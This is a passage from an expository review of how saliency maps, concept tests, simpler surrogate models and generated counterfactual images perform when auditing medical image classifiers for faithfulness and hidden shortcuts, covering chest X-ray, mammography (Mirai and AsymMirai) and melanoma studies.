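Many clinical studies use saliency maps to show where a disease is, although the maps' inventors meant them to explain a model's output. Besides running the scrambling test, Arun and colleagues judged eight methods on how well their maps located disease (localisation), whether two networks of the same design gave similar maps (repeatability), and whether networks of different designs did (reproducibility). They used 10,675 X-rays from a pneumothorax collection, in which experts had outlined the trapped air, and 14,863 from a pneumonia collection with boxes around the affected areas.

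They compared the maps with a network trained specifically to localise the disease and with a single fixed picture used for every patient. This picture was the average of all the outlines or boxes in the images used to develop the models. The score below is the area under the precision–recall curve. It is high when a map covers the marked area and little outside it, and a perfect score is 1.0.

| Source of the location | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
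|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average picture, same for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI builds on integrated gradients and highlights whole regions instead of pixels. It was the only method that clearly beat the average picture, so in most cases the radiologist would have learned at least as much about the location from that picture, which is the same for every patient. Arun and colleagues recommend a dedicated localisation network when people want to know the location. That advice seems right, though such a network needs training images with outlines, which take radiologists a long time to draw.

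XRAI, the method that best matched the experts' outlines, also failed the scrambling test on both diseases, which means its maps depended too little on what the model had learned. This is a good reason not to treat overlap with the outlines as a measure of faithfulness.

Repeatability was poor for most methods. Arun and colleagues compared maps from two separately trained copies of the same classifier, on a scale where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, the maps scored between 0.18 and 0.64 depending on the method, while two localisation networks scored 0.98. A low score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, because training is partly random and the two copies may rely on different cues, in which case faithful maps should differ.

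Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared saliency maps with radiologists at locating findings. They applied seven saliency methods to CheXpert images and examined ten findings, including an enlarged heart, lung lesions, and devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others, who knew which findings were present, drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point of each finding. A map scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the reference outline, and a radiologist scored a hit if the marked point did.

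Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven saliency methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was largest for small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Grad-CAM matched the full outlines of atelectasis and consolidation better than the three radiologists did, which is less surprising given that radiologists often disagree about where a hazy area ends. Grad-CAM's maps also tended to match the outlines better when the model was more confident.

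### A bad map or a bad model

A poor match between the saliency map and the outline can mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that the map is accurate and the model relies on something other than the disease. People often confuse the two, but a hospital should ignore the map in the first case and distrust the model in the second.

| | The model relies on the disease | The model relies on something else |
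|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | Highlights the disease | Highlights the other thing, which is a useful warning |
| Unfaithful map | May miss the disease and make a good model look bad | May highlight the disease and hide the problem |

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their hit rates can't separate these cases, though other facts sometimes help. Their model detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUROC of 0.97, but the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map fell on a device only 36% of the time. The error is probably in the map, because a model could hardly be that accurate without detecting the devices themselves, and a tube is much thinner than one square of the map. For pneumothorax, it is quite plausible that the map is faithful and the model relies on the wrong feature. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube implies a pneumothorax and lies mostly outside the outlined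 area, so a faithful map of a model that relies on tubes would score badly.

Radiologists' outlines therefore can't show whether a map is faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. By that standard, a faithful map for the networks that predicted race would have to cover most of the X-ray, because almost any patch carried the signal.

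The usual way to measure a saliency map's faithfulness is to erase the most highlighted pixels first and see how quickly the model's score falls. If it falls no faster than when random pixels are erased, the map doesn't show which pixels matter to the model. But an X-ray with holes in it looks unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the score might drop for that reason alone. They found no experiment that could reliably separate the model's errors from the map's. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that the results also depend on the size of the holes, what fills them, and whether the researcher tracks the score of the predicted disease or the correct one. Swapping the text between X-rays, as the auditors of the COVID-19 models did, is more convincing because the edited images still look like X-rays, but researchers must first suspect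 that the model relies on the text.

Some developers train networks to produce maps that highlight the lesion, which improves the overlap between the two. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against treating this improvement as evidence that the maps are more faithful. In its experiments on brain scans, networks classified pituitary tumours with more than 94% accuracy, but the brightest point of the map fell on the tumour less than 13% of the time, both with and without the extra training. The networks may have used something outside the tumour, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong area, and these figures don't show which.

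### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, whose feature maps keep the layout of the image until the last few steps. A vision transformer usually computes its scores from the class token, which has no position in the image. To use Grad-CAM on one, a researcher has to choose a layer and arrange its patch vectors back into a grid. Different choices can give different maps, and *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audits the ambiguity in how people apply the method.

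The results have not improved for Grad-CAM. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on the NIH collection and reused the Stanford outlines and human benchmark from Saporta and colleagues. Across 520 findings, the map's brightest point fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. The radiologists' benchmark was 88.8%. On the NIH images, the brightest point of the transformer's map never fell on a pneumothorax.

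Both networks' maps still passed the scrambling test. After the researchers scrambled only the last layer, the transformer's new maps barely resembled the old ones. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's concern that the test is too easy. A map that depends on the model can still be a poor guide to where the model found its evidence.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight general computer-vision networks and found that how the methods rank on convolutional networks does not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best on most of the networks when a hit only had to fall inside a box around the object. Tests with pixel-level outlines showed that these high scores came largely from the boxes being easy to hit. Seven of the eight networks were transformers or related designs, so the comparison with convolutional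 networks rests on little evidence.

For transformers, saliency maps can also be built from attention weights. One technique, attention rollout, averages the weights across the heads in each layer and combines the layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the class token. According to the overview *xAI-CV* (2025), attention-based maps matched abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), and physicians rated them higher. Nishankar and colleagues found that attention rollout gave stable maps that located objects poorly, and they could apply it to only one of their transformer designs. Neither overlap with abnormal regions nor physicians' ratings measure faithfulness, so it is still unclear whether attention-based maps explain a model's predictions better than Grad-CAM does.

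Another option is to build a transformer whose output is easier to trace back to individual patches. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes such a design, and its maps pass the scrambling test. That is a start, but Chapagai and colleagues' transformer also passed the test.

### Using maps to flag wrong answers

The most useful question for oversight is whether a saliency map can warn a radiologist that a particular answer is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their models reported were false alarms, depending on the model and the hospital.

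For each reported finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, adjusting for how much of the image the chest filled. A radiologist does something similar when checking whether the bright area is in a sensible place. The researchers compared this concentration measure with the model's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 means a measure separates correct findings from false alarms no better than chance.

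For the convolutional network, the map scored 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, while confidence scored 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. The transformer's maps scored between 0.52 and 0.54 at all three. Adding the map to an error detector that already used confidence, and was tuned at the NIH, improved the AUROC by at most about 0.01, and it made the detector worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. At the NIH, maps concentrated on the chest had gone with slightly more false alarms, so the detector rated predictions with such maps as more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi those predictions were less likely to be wrong.

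In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false alarms, which add to a radiologist's workload. Keeping only the half of the findings the network was most confident in would have lowered that share to 42%, and keeping the half whose saliency maps were most centred on the chest would have lowered it to 50%. At the NIH, selecting by map would have raised the share of false alarms from 64% to 65%.

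Unfaithful maps probably don't fully explain the result. The convolutional network averages each feature map and then adds up the weighted averages. In this kind of network, the Grad-CAM values before the last step add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. In the two-map example, 2 − 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is the model's evidence for pneumonia. The map therefore shows how the score divides among the squares, although each square already combines information from a wide area of the image. Like a correct answer, a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence, usually inside the chest, so their maps look alike. Two other methods, which don't rely on this calculation, gave the same overall result.

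The test measured how concentrated the maps were on the chest, which is crude because it doesn't distinguish the right part of a lung from the wrong part. A person might notice more. No radiologists read X-rays with the maps, so the study doesn't measure what clinicians would do with them. It also examined answers one at a time, so a developer might still find an unsuspected shortcut by looking through many maps.

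The maps did help in one analysis. When the researchers refitted the error detector on labelled Stanford cases, adding the map raised its AUROC for missed findings by 0.03 for the convolutional network and 0.05 for the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues still think a hospital should use its labelled cases to adjust thresholds and confidence scores. At Stanford, the convolutional network caught fewer than 1% of edema cases with the NIH threshold, down from 42% at the NIH. It still ranked patients with edema above those without it fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so a new threshold could recover many of the missed cases without using the maps.

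## Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody is looking for?

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a text marker can test this without saliency maps or other explanations, by pasting the marker onto some X-rays, erasing it from others and counting how many of the model's answers change. Explanations would be more valuable for finding unknown shortcuts, which nobody checking the model has thought to test.

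Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who received a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and didn't know that it relied on a hospital's tag. They asked whether explanations would lead her to the fault.

### Planting a shortcut and confirming that the model uses it

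The researchers trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray and to name dog breeds in photographs. Before training, they altered the images of one class. In one version, they added a tag reading "MGH" to the hand X-rays of children before puberty. In others, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but a viewer could well miss the blur.

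A network trained on such images might still ignore the shortcut, so the researchers measured its effect. They took X-rays that had no tag and that the network did not assign to the pre-puberty class. Then they added the tag and calculated the share that switched to that class:

$$\text{score}=P(\text{answer with tag is pre-puberty}\mid\text{answer without tag is something else})$$

If 180 of 200 such X-rays switch, the score is 0.90. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as a shortcut model. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three planted signals.

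This score is the usual test for a known shortcut. It also works for some cues that nobody can paste onto an image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes an image generator that changes the view of a chest X-ray. The stronger the link the researchers had planted between view and pleural effusion, the more often a classifier's answer changed with the view. Harmless changes, such as flips and small shifts, showed no such trend.

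### Tags that light up in every model

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of saliency map: plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. They compared each map with the shortcut's true location, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the hand X-rays, the results were:

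| Method | Tag, shortcut model | Tag, normal model | Blur, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, and only somewhat less when the model did not. Guided Backprop, which failed the 2018 scrambling test, matched the tag best in both kinds of model. None of the methods located the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was.

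To imitate an auditor who has never seen the shortcut, the researchers compared the two models' maps on X-rays without a tag. If the maps look alike, the auditor can't use them to detect the shortcut. Guided Backprop's maps had a similarity of 0.75, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the maps give no reliable warning. The other methods' maps did differ, with similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But an auditor normally has no version of the model without the shortcut for comparison, and Arun and colleagues found that even two copies of a model trained in the same way can produce quite different maps.

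Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found stronger evidence of false alarms in photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none, and trained networks on each set. The networks trained on the uneven set relied on the watermark, as their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it no longer distinguished dogs from cats. Yet five saliency methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly a map highlighted that area, while whether the network had learned to use it explained at most 3%.

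Some of that highlighting may have been justified. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training dropped from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.85 on the unevenly marked test images, so the watermark did affect their predictions. A developer would still have been wrong to conclude that the networks had learned a shortcut. Such a false alarm does little harm if the developer then removes the mark and measures the change, but much more if the developer treats the map as proof.

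Running the same audit on models where there is nothing real to find shows how often it gives false alarms. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this with melanoma classifiers in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 classifiers to detect one known visual feature each, such as a pigment pattern, and audited them by editing features with an image generator. The audit identified the right feature in all 16, but it also found statistically significant responses in classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. The researchers could tell the two groups apart only by comparing the sizes of the responses, adjusted for how much each classifier's scores normally vary.

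### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures whether a model's answer depends on a concept the auditor chooses, such as a hospital tag. The auditor collects images that share the concept, and a simple classifier finds the direction in the model's internal activity that separates them from other images. The software then measures whether moving the activity in that direction raises the model's score for a class.

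TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised no false alarms on normal models, but it struggled with the blur. When the researchers tested only the anatomy a radiologist would examine, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results for shortcut and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, so an auditor who didn't think to test for a tag would have seen a normal result.

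Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, so in principle nobody has to name them. The researchers also tried this, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

The remaining family of explanations ranks training images by their influence on a particular answer. The method, called influence functions, estimates how much the model's error on a test image would change if a given training image counted for more. When the test image was a tagged X-ray, tagged training images rose in the shortcut model's ranking. An auditor would find the fault this way only by picking a tagged X-ray and noticing what the top images had in common. A common check on such rankings measures the share of top-ranked images that come from the test image's own class. That share went up in shortcut models, which makes them look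 better, so the check could mislead an auditor.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants judged dog-breed models, not X-ray models. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

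| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, all three explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop to the middle of the scale. The researchers count this as a failure because these participants didn't reject the model. That seems a little harsh for SmoothGrad and TCAV, since a developer with doubts might run more tests. Influence functions made participants equally doubtful about the normal model, so they didn't help them tell the two models apart.

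The study is weaker evidence about radiologists, who know what a hand X-ray should show and might dismiss a model that relies on lettering. They might also be so used to seeing lettering on X-rays that they overlook it.

Participants may have failed to find the shortcut because the explanations contained no sign of it, or because people couldn't see the signs that were there. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue for the second possibility. They trained 200 networks on pictures of simple shapes, 100 with a planted shortcut and 100 without, and then trained a separate classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations alone. On new networks, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps revealed the shortcut even for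 many images that didn't contain it.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores. In their toy example, maps of random noise scored 0.97 on the measure for known shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues report that random images score close to zero in their setup, so the criticism may apply less to their figures. Either way, the classifier isn't yet a tool for finding unknown shortcuts, because it learned from 70 networks that all had the same planted shortcut.

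### A more hopeful result on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner concluded in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023) that two methods can reliably identify shortcuts. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from the CheXpert collection and added a mark to some of the images, either a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction across the lower part. The mark appeared on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and on none of the others. The test images had the same mix as the training images, so the AUROC rose with this percentage and was almost perfect at 100%.

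One of the successful methods, SHAP, divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them and works out how much each patch contributes to the score. The other, Attri-Net, is itself a classifier, not an add-on to one. It produces a map for each disease and then computes the score from the maps with a simple formula.

Sun and colleagues measured how much of the planted mark fell within the brightest 10% of each map, and how much the map changed when they added the mark. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but was weak on the bright lines, which don't fit neatly into its patches. Attri-Net gave the most balanced results. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop did poorly, and Guided Backprop highlighted the marks about as much whether or not the model relied on them.

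The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or Attri-Net, and both teams found that Guided Backprop gives false alarms. Sun and colleagues also knew where the mark was, and they scored only images for which adding the mark changed the model's answer. That selection step is itself a test that exposes a known shortcut. Their study involved no human users, though they describe experiments with users as the ultimate assessment of whether an explanation is useful.

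Their results still give some hope of finding unknown shortcuts that are visible and common. The arrows on the COVID-19 images and the word PORTABLE were shortcuts of this kind. If half of the diseased patients' X-rays have a tag, a developer who opens ten of them at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing no tags. If only 1 X-ray in 100 has the mark, a developer who opens 50 has a 61% chance of seeing no marked images, which is the situation Adebayo and colleagues simulated with untagged images.

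### Searching without a suspect

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how well people find shortcuts in medical image models with and without explanations when they don't know what to look for. The closest is a test of an AI auditor on models that use patient records. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, in each of 24 copies. They mixed these with 8 clean models and gave all 32 to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. It could only submit patient data and see the predictions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws.

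GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check the researchers had set in advance, though most of those described real but small irregularities. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to expect.

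This result is encouraging for a blind search, and the auditor achieved it without saliency maps or other ready-made explanations. But each stroke patient was described by 25 named variables, which an auditor can change one at a time. An X-ray is a grid of pixels with no variable for whether a tag is present, so an auditor has to discover the variables before testing them. Extracting a model's internal features could supply a list of variables, and an AI agent could then pick out the suspicious ones.

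Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) describes software that finds systematic errors in medical image classifiers by automatically grouping cases, using other medical data as well as the images, without anyone having to name a shortcut first. However, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that an auditor may not be able to tell from such a group which cue caused the errors. Their own method maps where the shortcut lies, but it requires a second network trained to predict the suspected attribute, so it works only for attributes the auditor already knows about.

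### Planted and natural shortcuts

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know what an explanation should reveal, which they almost never know for a hospital's model. These tests can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions. If a method misses a strong, deliberate blur, there is little reason for confidence that it would find a faint difference between scanners. Success is harder to generalise because natural cues overlap with one another and with the disease, whereas a planted tag has sharp edges and a known location, and the researchers choose how closely it follows the diagnosis.

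*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* shows that it is harder to identify the shortcut a model uses when researchers haven't planted it themselves. The researchers attached small classifiers to successive stages of an image network and tracked how confident each one was. Earlier work had found that planted squares affect the later stages and planted noise the earlier ones. Chest drains had much the same effect as the squares. For X-rays from different scanners, confidence rose early, as with noise, but one manufacturer's images also had an "R" marker in the corner, so the researchers couldn't tell which cue was responsible. They also inspected five images and found three that were labeled "no drain" but showed a drain.

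An auditor can look for a natural shortcut without knowing in advance what it is by covering the anatomy that should matter. In *Mask of Truth*, networks trained and tested on X-rays with a box blacked out over the lungs still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model using only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the rest of the image evidently contained other clues. Some of these clues may be legitimate, since an effusion can extend beyond the masked area.

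However, masking doesn't identify the cue, so the researchers used SHAP, which they chose because of Sun and colleagues' results. The SHAP maps highlighted pacemakers, which a developer could investigate, but also areas at the edge of the image for no apparent reason.

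## Audits of breast cancer risk and skin lesion models

A bright patch at the edge of an X-ray shows a developer where to look, but not what the model responds to there. Researchers have tried to find out by building a simpler model that behaves like the original, and by generating altered images and asking doctors to describe the changes.

### Mirai and its simpler copy

Mirai predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from a routine mammogram. The mammogram's four images show each breast from above and from an angle. According to the review *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*, Mirai's developers trained it on 210,819 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital. A convolutional network turns each image into feature maps, and a transformer combines the maps from all four images into risk scores.

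Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, ran Mirai on public collections that showed only one breast per patient. Mirai needs images of both, so they used a mirror image for the missing side, and Mirai rated every patient as low risk. They then took complete examinations and replaced one side with a mirror image of the other. The scores were low again, even for breasts with lesions that needed attention. Mirai evidently depends on differences between the left and right breast.

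They built AsymMirai to use only those differences. It keeps the convolutional part of Mirai but drops the transformer. At each position, it measures how much the features of the left breast differ from those of the right, then finds the window, covering a twenty-fifth of the image, where the difference is largest. If $d(w)$ is the difference in window $w$, the risk score is the average of the largest differences in the two views:

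$$s=\tfrac12\Big(\max_w d_{\text{above}}(w)+\max_w d_{\text{angled}}(w)\Big)$$

If the largest difference is 0.6 from above and 0.4 from the angle, the score is 0.5.

The study used 210,067 screening examinations of 81,824 patients from Emory University's collection. The comparison with Mirai covered 16,314 patients whom the team had kept out of AsymMirai's training. The AUROCs were:

| Cancer within | Mirai | AsymMirai |
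|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

AsymMirai performs slightly but consistently worse than Mirai, and the difference is larger than chance would explain. The one-year figures overstate how well both models predict future cancer, because some cancers diagnosed within a year may already have been present on the mammogram.

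### How much AsymMirai explains about Mirai

The correlation between AsymMirai's and Mirai's scores was 0.68 for one-year risk and about 0.70 for the longer periods. Squaring 0.70 gives 0.49, so AsymMirai's score accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain Mirai's output when the two models disagree.

Even the shared half is weaker evidence than it seems. AsymMirai uses Mirai's convolutional network, so some agreement was likely, and two models can also give similar scores for different reasons. The mirror experiment is better evidence because it altered the images themselves. However, no real patient has two identical breasts, so a model may not behave typically on such images.

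Three patients who did not develop cancer show how using one model to explain another can mislead. One had implants in both breasts, but one image left out an implant. AsymMirai treated this as a real difference between the breasts and gave her a moderate risk score, while Mirai placed her in the 20th percentile. A radiologist who used AsymMirai's map to explain Mirai would have wrongly attributed the error to Mirai. For the other two patients, AsymMirai responded to a badly positioned breast and to harmless calcium deposits. Mirai also scored these patients high, in the 84th and 95th percentiles, and may have made the same errors.

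A hospital could avoid this problem by using AsymMirai instead of Mirai. AsymMirai's map displays the numbers that produce its score, so it is faithful to the model, while a saliency map added afterwards may not be. Like a saliency map, though, it gives only a location. Switching would also lower AUROC by about 0.05.

The map may also help people judge when to rely on the score. In 183 patients whose highlighted window stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next, AsymMirai's three-year AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.68 overall. This finding is promising but fragile, because the researchers chose how much movement to allow after seeing the results, and only five of the 549 patients with such stable windows developed cancer.

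Ordinary testing found problems that may matter more. Mirai's three-year AUROC was 0.69 for African American patients and 0.77 for White patients, and AsymMirai had a similar gap. Donnelly and colleagues point to Mirai's training data, less than 4% of which came from African American patients. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, reports a concordance index of 0.63. This measure is similar to AUROC but also accounts for when each cancer appeared. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports values of 0.76 to 0.81 from earlier tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. A hospital could notice such a drop without AsymMirai, and could then use AsymMirai to look for misaligned images.

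### Generating counterfactual images of skin lesions

Counterfactual images don't require anybody to guess what to keep, as a simpler model does if it is to work as an explanation. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used these images in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2023) to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. DeepDerm and ModelDerm are academic models, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller rebuild of a competition winner.

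The audit covered ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held against the skin. For each classifier and each type of image, the researchers trained a separate generator, ten in all. A generator takes a real picture and a target score, and produces an altered picture. Training reduces the sum of three penalties:

$$L=L_{\text{realism}}+3\,L_{\text{similarity}}+L_{\text{target}}$$

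The realism penalty comes from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The similarity penalty is high if the generator can't turn its altered picture back into the original. The target penalty grows with the gap between the classifier's score for the new picture and the requested score. The classifier stays fixed throughout.

The team chose the weight of 3 by judgement. The older method they adapted used 100, and they lowered it until people could see the changes. A lower weight gives the generator more freedom to make unnecessary changes, so its pictures don't necessarily show the smallest changes that would flip the answer.

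The generator made two pictures from each original, one meant to score 0.05 on the classifier, or almost certainly benign, and one meant to score 0.95. The researchers kept an original only if all five classifiers scored both pictures on the correct side of the threshold and neither of two dermatologists saw obvious flaws in them. That left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs.

The same two dermatologists then examined each pair independently, without knowing which classifier it came from or which picture was meant to look malignant. They chose the picture they thought was more likely to show melanoma and listed every difference they noticed. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new terms. This process can help find unknown shortcuts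 because nobody has to name the cue before the search begins.

### Sensible and irrelevant cues

The commonest difference was a darker lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs for every classifier. They use that sign themselves, along with several others that emerged, such as an irregular network of pigment and a blue-white haze over the lesion. Many of the cues outside the lesion were harder to defend:

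| Cue | Effect on the classifiers | Medical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Established sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Established sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Possible sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | May hint at the place on the body |
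| Pinker image | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | None, probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in photographs | None established |

ModelDerm's reversed response to dark lesions appeared on dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training data. A clinic could avoid this error by not using the model on such images, and an ordinary accuracy test on them would support the same decision.

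The team also made saliency maps for SIIM-ISIC with three methods, including Grad-CAM. The maps showed only that the model may focus on the lesion, and even this result was not consistent across methods. Such limited results are to be expected when the relevant cues are colours and textures that overlap in the same place or cover the whole image.

Counterfactuals also helped the researchers distinguish reasonable mistakes from less defensible ones. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. It misclassified another benign lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture, which is much harder to justify.

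Medically sensible cues don't guarantee accuracy, however. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which picture in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers detected melanoma more accurately. All five performed unsatisfactorily on 282 images from Stanford clinics that none of them could have trained on. This external test was enough to show that nobody should rely on them, and the counterfactuals helped identify possible causes of their poor performance. The same laboratory had also audited COVID-19 models with generated images, and an external test had been enough to show that nobody should rely on those models either.

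### Changes the generator makes on its own

The weak point of this method is that a doctor sees every change the generator made, including any that had no effect on the classifier. For example, if melanoma patients in the training photographs had more body hair, a generator might add hair simply because it usually accompanies melanoma.

The older method was prone to this because its discriminator compared each generated picture with real pictures that the classifier had scored similarly. This rewarded the generator for copying anything common among those real pictures. DeGrave and colleagues removed that reward by having the discriminator compare generated pictures with all real ones.

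*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis (DeGrave, 2024), describes how the researchers tested the change with a planted cue. They trained a melanoma classifier on images without red dots, so it could not have learned to associate them with melanoma. Then they put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators. The older version altered the dot when it changed a picture from benign to malignant, which could have led an auditor to conclude wrongly that the classifier used the dot. The revised version left the dot unchanged.

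This is a good test, but it covers a cue that would not have helped the classifier and that a generator can change separately. Suppose a classifier responds only to dark lesions, and dark lesions usually appear on darker skin. Darkening only the lesion might make the picture look unrealistic, so the generator might darken the skin too. Cooke and colleagues had a similar problem when they used their generator to add edema to X-rays and it also enlarged the heart.

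The team also compared two generated pictures with each other, instead of a generated one with the original, to cancel out any change that the generator makes every time. They retrained a generator for Scanoma and found that the main differences persisted, so the differences were not accidents of one training run.

In the most convincing check, the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula instead of a generator and recorded how the scores changed. Pinker images were scored as more benign by DeepDerm and more malignant by Scanoma. These changes, and those for the other classifiers, were in the directions the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is sizeable for something a camera setting could cause. Most of the other cues, such as an irregular pigment network,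 cannot be tested this way because nobody can reliably add them to a photograph without altering anything else.

The role of brightness was much less clear. The 2023 preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* presented the darker surrounding skin in generated malignant pictures as an insight into why these classifiers do worse on dark skin, though it acknowledged that the pictures could not separate skin tone from lighting. The researchers later brightened and darkened real photographs using three methods, and the results depended heavily on the method. DeGrave's thesis therefore leaves the link to skin tone open. An auditor who relied only on the generated pictures could easily have reported a bias that the evidence didn't establish.

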